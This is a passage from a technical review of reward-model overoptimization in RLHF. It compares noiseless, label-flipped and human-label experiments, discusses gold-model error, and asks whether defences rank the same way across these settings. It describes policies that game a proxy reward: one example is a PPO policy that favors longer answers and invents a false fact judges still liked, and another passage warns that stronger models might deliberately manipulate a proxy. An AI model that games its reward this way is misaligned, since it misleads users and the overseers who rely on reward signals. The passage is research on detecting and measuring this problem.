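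*When Human Preferences Flip* examines errors that depend on the pair. It calls a uniform flip rate ungrounded and predicts the chance of a flip from the responses' lengths, how improbable the text is under a language model, and how clearly the model separates the two responses. The paper expects long or difficult text to cause more mistakes. Its experiments test the method with an artificial noise model built from such features. They reverse the label of every pair to which the noise model gives a flip probability of at least 0.8, so certain kinds of pair always have the wrong label.

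With 40% of labels reversed this way on the HH Golden dataset, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 99% to 59%. Two variants that correct for a single flip rate reached 57% and 61%. The paper's own method, which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, stayed at 99%. However, the experiment has no matching runs with uniform flips, so it doesn't show that errors concentrated on certain pairs do more harm. The artificial errors also followed features the method could measure, which may not be true of errors in human data.

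The paper also reports how often a language-model judge preferred each trained policy to its starting model, and noise affected these win rates very differently from the accuracies. On HH Golden, reversing 10% of labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 99% to 94%, but its win rate fell from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, reversing 40% lowered accuracy from 68% to 52%, close to chance, while the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a given kind of noise affects a policy. The judge isn't a gold model either, and it may have biases.

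In one test, Pan and colleagues went beyond accuracy and trained policies against their reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A language model then scored the safety of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The score was 0.727 with ordinary reward-model training and 0.745 with their method, which leaves out ill-fitting labels. They acknowledge that the method may fail when the errors imitate a systematic pattern in the clean data. If most annotators preferred longer responses, that bias would be hard to detect, because the labels that fit the pattern would be the wrong ones.

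## Do noiseless experiments understate overoptimization?

Noiseless experiments probably understate overoptimization relative to training on the same number of human labels, but nobody has measured by how much. They show that gold reward can fall, but are a poor guide to how far it falls in practice. They can also hide differences between defences, though no one has shown that they rank defences in the wrong order.

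### Human, noisy and consistent labels compared

The most direct evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues (2023), who ran the same training process on three sets of labels. The starting policy, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. One set of labels came from crowdworkers, one from AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators with 25% of their labels flipped, and one from a single GPT-4 prompt.

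They trained a proxy on each set of labels and optimized against it with best-of-n, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the responses best-of-n selects. As they increased n or the number of PPO steps, they measured how often the policy's responses beat Davinci003's on 805 instructions. Crowdworkers judged the policies trained on human labels. The simulated annotators, without label flips, judged the policies trained on the noisy labels. GPT-4, given the same prompt that had produced its labels, judged the policies trained on those labels.

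With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. With the GPT-4 labels it didn't fall. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO with the GPT-4 labels, while PPO did better with human labels. These are the reported win rates, in percent, for the first two sets:

| Method | Human labels, human judges | Noisy simulated labels, simulated judges |
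|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 | 41.9 |
| Best-of-n | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |

PPO gained 10.8 points with human labels and 10.1 in the noisy simulation, so the simulator reproduced the improvement well. The fall after the peak appears only in plots. (The paper gives the human best-of-n result as best-of-1024 in one place and, rounded to 51%, as best-of-16 in another. If these are separate measurements, the win rate hardly changed between the two.)

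A small fall in win rate would be hard to detect. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two policies have to differ by roughly 5 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Errors by the human judges also shrink the differences. If a judge is wrong a quarter of the time, a true fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 5. So the decline in the human data, if it's real, is probably larger than it looks.

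Response lengths suggest that the simulator matches human labels more closely under best-of-n than under PPO. The starting policy's responses averaged 278 characters. Best-of-128 raised this to 680 with human labels and 705 with noisy simulated ones, while 80 steps of PPO raised it to 624 with human labels and 863 with simulated ones. Some of the difference under PPO may come from the KL penalty, which was ten times as large in the human runs (0.02 compared with 0.002). With human labels, responses became shorter between 40 and 200 steps, so increasing length can't explain the decline in performance there.

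These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, simple instructions and a small group of crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 of 34 candidates, and all 16 agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. An unscreened group would probably have produced noisier labels.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models and new human labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a "non-synthetic" test without a gold model, but it uses GPT-4o in place of human judges and doesn't compare clean and noisy labels. The test's reward model agreed with 83% of the held-out labels, so uniform flips could have affected at most about 17% of them.

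The price of labels is hardly an obstacle. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and $242 for each policy they evaluated. At those rates, a ten-point curve would cost about $5,400.

### Is label noise what causes the decline?

Dubois and colleagues suspected that variability in human labels contributes to overoptimization by making the reward model worse. In their best-of-n tests without label flips, there was no decline with either the single GPT-4 prompt or the 13 annotators. Overoptimization was strongest with flips and 13 annotators together, and it also seemed to occur with flips alone. They conclude that the flips cause most of the effect.

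The table puts these results next to the human ones. The error rates are estimates from how often an annotation differed from the majority, using the same conversion as before, and they assume independent errors. The row with 17.5% flips assumes that Dubois and colleagues applied them to the 13 annotators' labels:

| Labels | Estimated error rate | Decline in the tested range? |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 8% | No |
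| 13 annotators | 20% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 26% | Yes |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | 29% | Apparently |
| 13 annotators, 17.5% flips | 31% | No |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 35% | Yes |

The crowdworkers' labels contained less random error than the 13 annotators' labels with 17.5% flips, but only the crowdworkers' labels led to a decline. Human-level random noise therefore doesn't seem enough to reproduce that decline in this simulator.

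One explanation is that the crowdworkers shared biases, which damage the proxy without making annotators disagree. In that case, an experiment with a realistic amount of random noise would also understate overoptimization, and the extra random errors from flipping 25% of labels would be making up for missing systematic ones. Another is that the curves are too noisy to support such fine distinctions. The human row also comes from a different test, with other judges and two more optimization methods.

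### Whether gold reward falls at all

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall under both best-of-n and PPO with error-free labels, so a decline doesn't require noise. They trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, almost twice as many as Coste and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues also report visually similar results in the setting of WebGPT, a language model that answers questions using a web browser.

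But a noiseless experiment can miss the decline in gold reward if optimization stops too soon. In the best-of-n formula, a clean proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.15 (invented numbers) peaks at 11.1 nats, which takes an n of about 180,000. A run that stopped at n = 12,500 would show only a rising curve. If label flips raised β to 0.2, the peak would move to 6.25 nats, well within the range of that run. A noiseless run that shows no decline is therefore weak evidence that none would occur with human labels.

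Instead of flipping labels, researchers can reveal the peak by optimizing further, using smaller proxies or training on less data, as Khalaf and colleagues did.

Human labels don't always cause an early decline either. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ran best-of-n up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, against three reward models trained on human comparisons and against ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Quality, as judged by humans, seemed to fall much faster with ROUGE than with the reward models. In AlpacaFarm, the best n was only about 16, so its early peak may be unusual.

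In the same summarization experiments, human labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward to be about equally good, although PPO had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a gold model, so the human labels support this one noiseless result.

### How far it falls

For a fixed number of labels, noiseless experiments show close to the best case, because flipped labels make the proxy less accurate and lower the gold-reward peak. A noiseless curve for 46,000 comparisons is therefore probably too optimistic a forecast for 46,000 human labels.

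Leaving out label noise isn't much of a problem if noise acts only like a smaller dataset. By the effective-sample rule, a noiseless curve for 11,500 comparisons would be a good forecast for 46,000 comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped. The experiments would still get the shape of the curve right, and would only underestimate how many labels it takes to produce it.

Aouad and colleagues provide some support for this. Besides best-of-n, they tested exponential tilting, which gives each sampled response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. As with best-of-n, the highest gold gain followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, both with and without noise. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, R² was 0.991 with clean labels and 0.947 with noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it was 0.989 and 0.953.

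These fits describe how the peak grows but not the fall after it. Because they come from a single pass through the data, they also leave out most of the harm from memorized labels. To separate that harm from the loss of information, one could train proxies on 46,000 comparisons with some labels flipped and others on 11,500 clean ones, and compare the whole curves. Coste and colleagues varied the amount of data but kept the flip rate at 25%.

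The noisy experiments don't measure the real size of the decline either, since Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% noise rate because it produces a decline. Experiments at that rate can show that the simulator can imitate a decline, but the size of the decline depends on the rate.

The gold model's scale adds another difficulty. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed toward bad responses (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22), so a policy had more room to lose gold reward than to gain it. Human satisfaction may not be skewed in the same way, and a fall of one standard deviation in gold score doesn't correspond to a fixed change in human preference.

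### Errors that flipping labels leaves out

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several sources of reward-model failure. The reward model may be unable to fit the preferences, it may overfit its training data, and the policy may be optimized imperfectly. Gold experiments can include all of these, and flipped labels mainly worsen the overfitting. But these experiments leave out any error in the gold model, because they treat its score as correct by definition.

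Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Labels can differ from what people want when a response only appears to do what they asked for. Their example is a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a gold model makes the same kind of mistake, the proxy learns it from the labels, and a policy that exploits it raises both the proxy and gold scores.

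Suppose the true quality of responses has a variance of 1, the gold model adds an independent error with a variance of 0.2, and the proxy inherits that error and adds another independent error with a variance of 0.2. If all three are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by 1.2/1.4 = 0.86 points but expected true quality by only 1/1.4 = 0.71 points. The experiment therefore shows a shortfall of 0.14 points when the true shortfall is 0.29, because the inherited error raises the gold score without improving true quality. Flipping labels doesn't correct this, since it increases the proxy's own error without revealing the gold model's.

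Human judges don't necessarily solve this problem. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers judged policies trained on crowdworkers' labels. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy answered in one sentence that the German people did. The policy trained with PPO on human labels wrote a paragraph that credited "Mayor Otto von Bismarck" with expanding the city, though Bismarck was never its mayor. Dubois and colleagues write that their judges tended to prefer longer responses, but that it was unclear whether training had made the answers more accurate.

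Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may share mistakes with the gold model that they didn't learn from its labels. This too would usually make overoptimization look milder. That fits with Eisenstein and colleagues, who saw stronger overoptimization under PPO with PaLM 2 as the judge. But the bias could reverse far from the training data if the gold model gives low scores to unusual responses that people would like.

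Mathematics offers a partial check, because correct answers are known. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 open-source reward models that had not been trained on their gold model's labels. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted one curve to the proxy score, g, and another to the true reward, f. Their measure of overoptimization is the area between the curves, relative to the area under f:

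γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f.

They calculated γ once with a gold model's scores as f and once with the accuracy of the answers, then examined how well 16 designs for a reward-model test predicted each version. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, each design's R² values for the two versions differed by less than 0.01. With a specialized mathematics model, the differences reached 0.11. A gold model can thus be a good substitute for the truth for comparing proxies. But γ can be large even if the true reward never falls, so these results don't show whether the gold model understates a decline.

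Two further limitations bias the results in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that can. In that case, the experiments would understate overoptimization. The usual gold experiment also never updates the proxy, while developers can collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stay the same and the total distance d is split evenly over k rounds, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. An experiment with a single fixed proxy would then exaggerate the decline in gold score.

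### Which defence does best

In AlpacaFarm, best-of-1024 ranked above PPO with GPT-4 labels but below it with human labels. Consistent labels can therefore produce the wrong ranking of optimization methods, at least in a simulator whose judge is the same model that supplied the labels.

The evidence is weaker for defences. In best-of-n, only Coste and colleagues' noisy runs showed that mean optimization could fail, so a noiseless experiment would have missed this. But their win rates don't clearly favor a different objective under noise.

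Soft best-of-n can help only after the gold reward starts to decline, so a noiseless run that ends before the peak would make it look useless. A longer run with clean labels would correct that impression. WARM outperformed its competitors with both clean and noisy labels, so noise changed the size of its advantage but not its rank.

Across 11 models and training methods, the rank correlation between results from AlpacaFarm's noisy simulator and human results was 0.98. But the human win rates ran from 6.5% to almost 70%, so most of the systems were easy to rank. Defences often differ by only one to three percentage points, and 805 human judgments per policy would be too few to distinguish them reliably.
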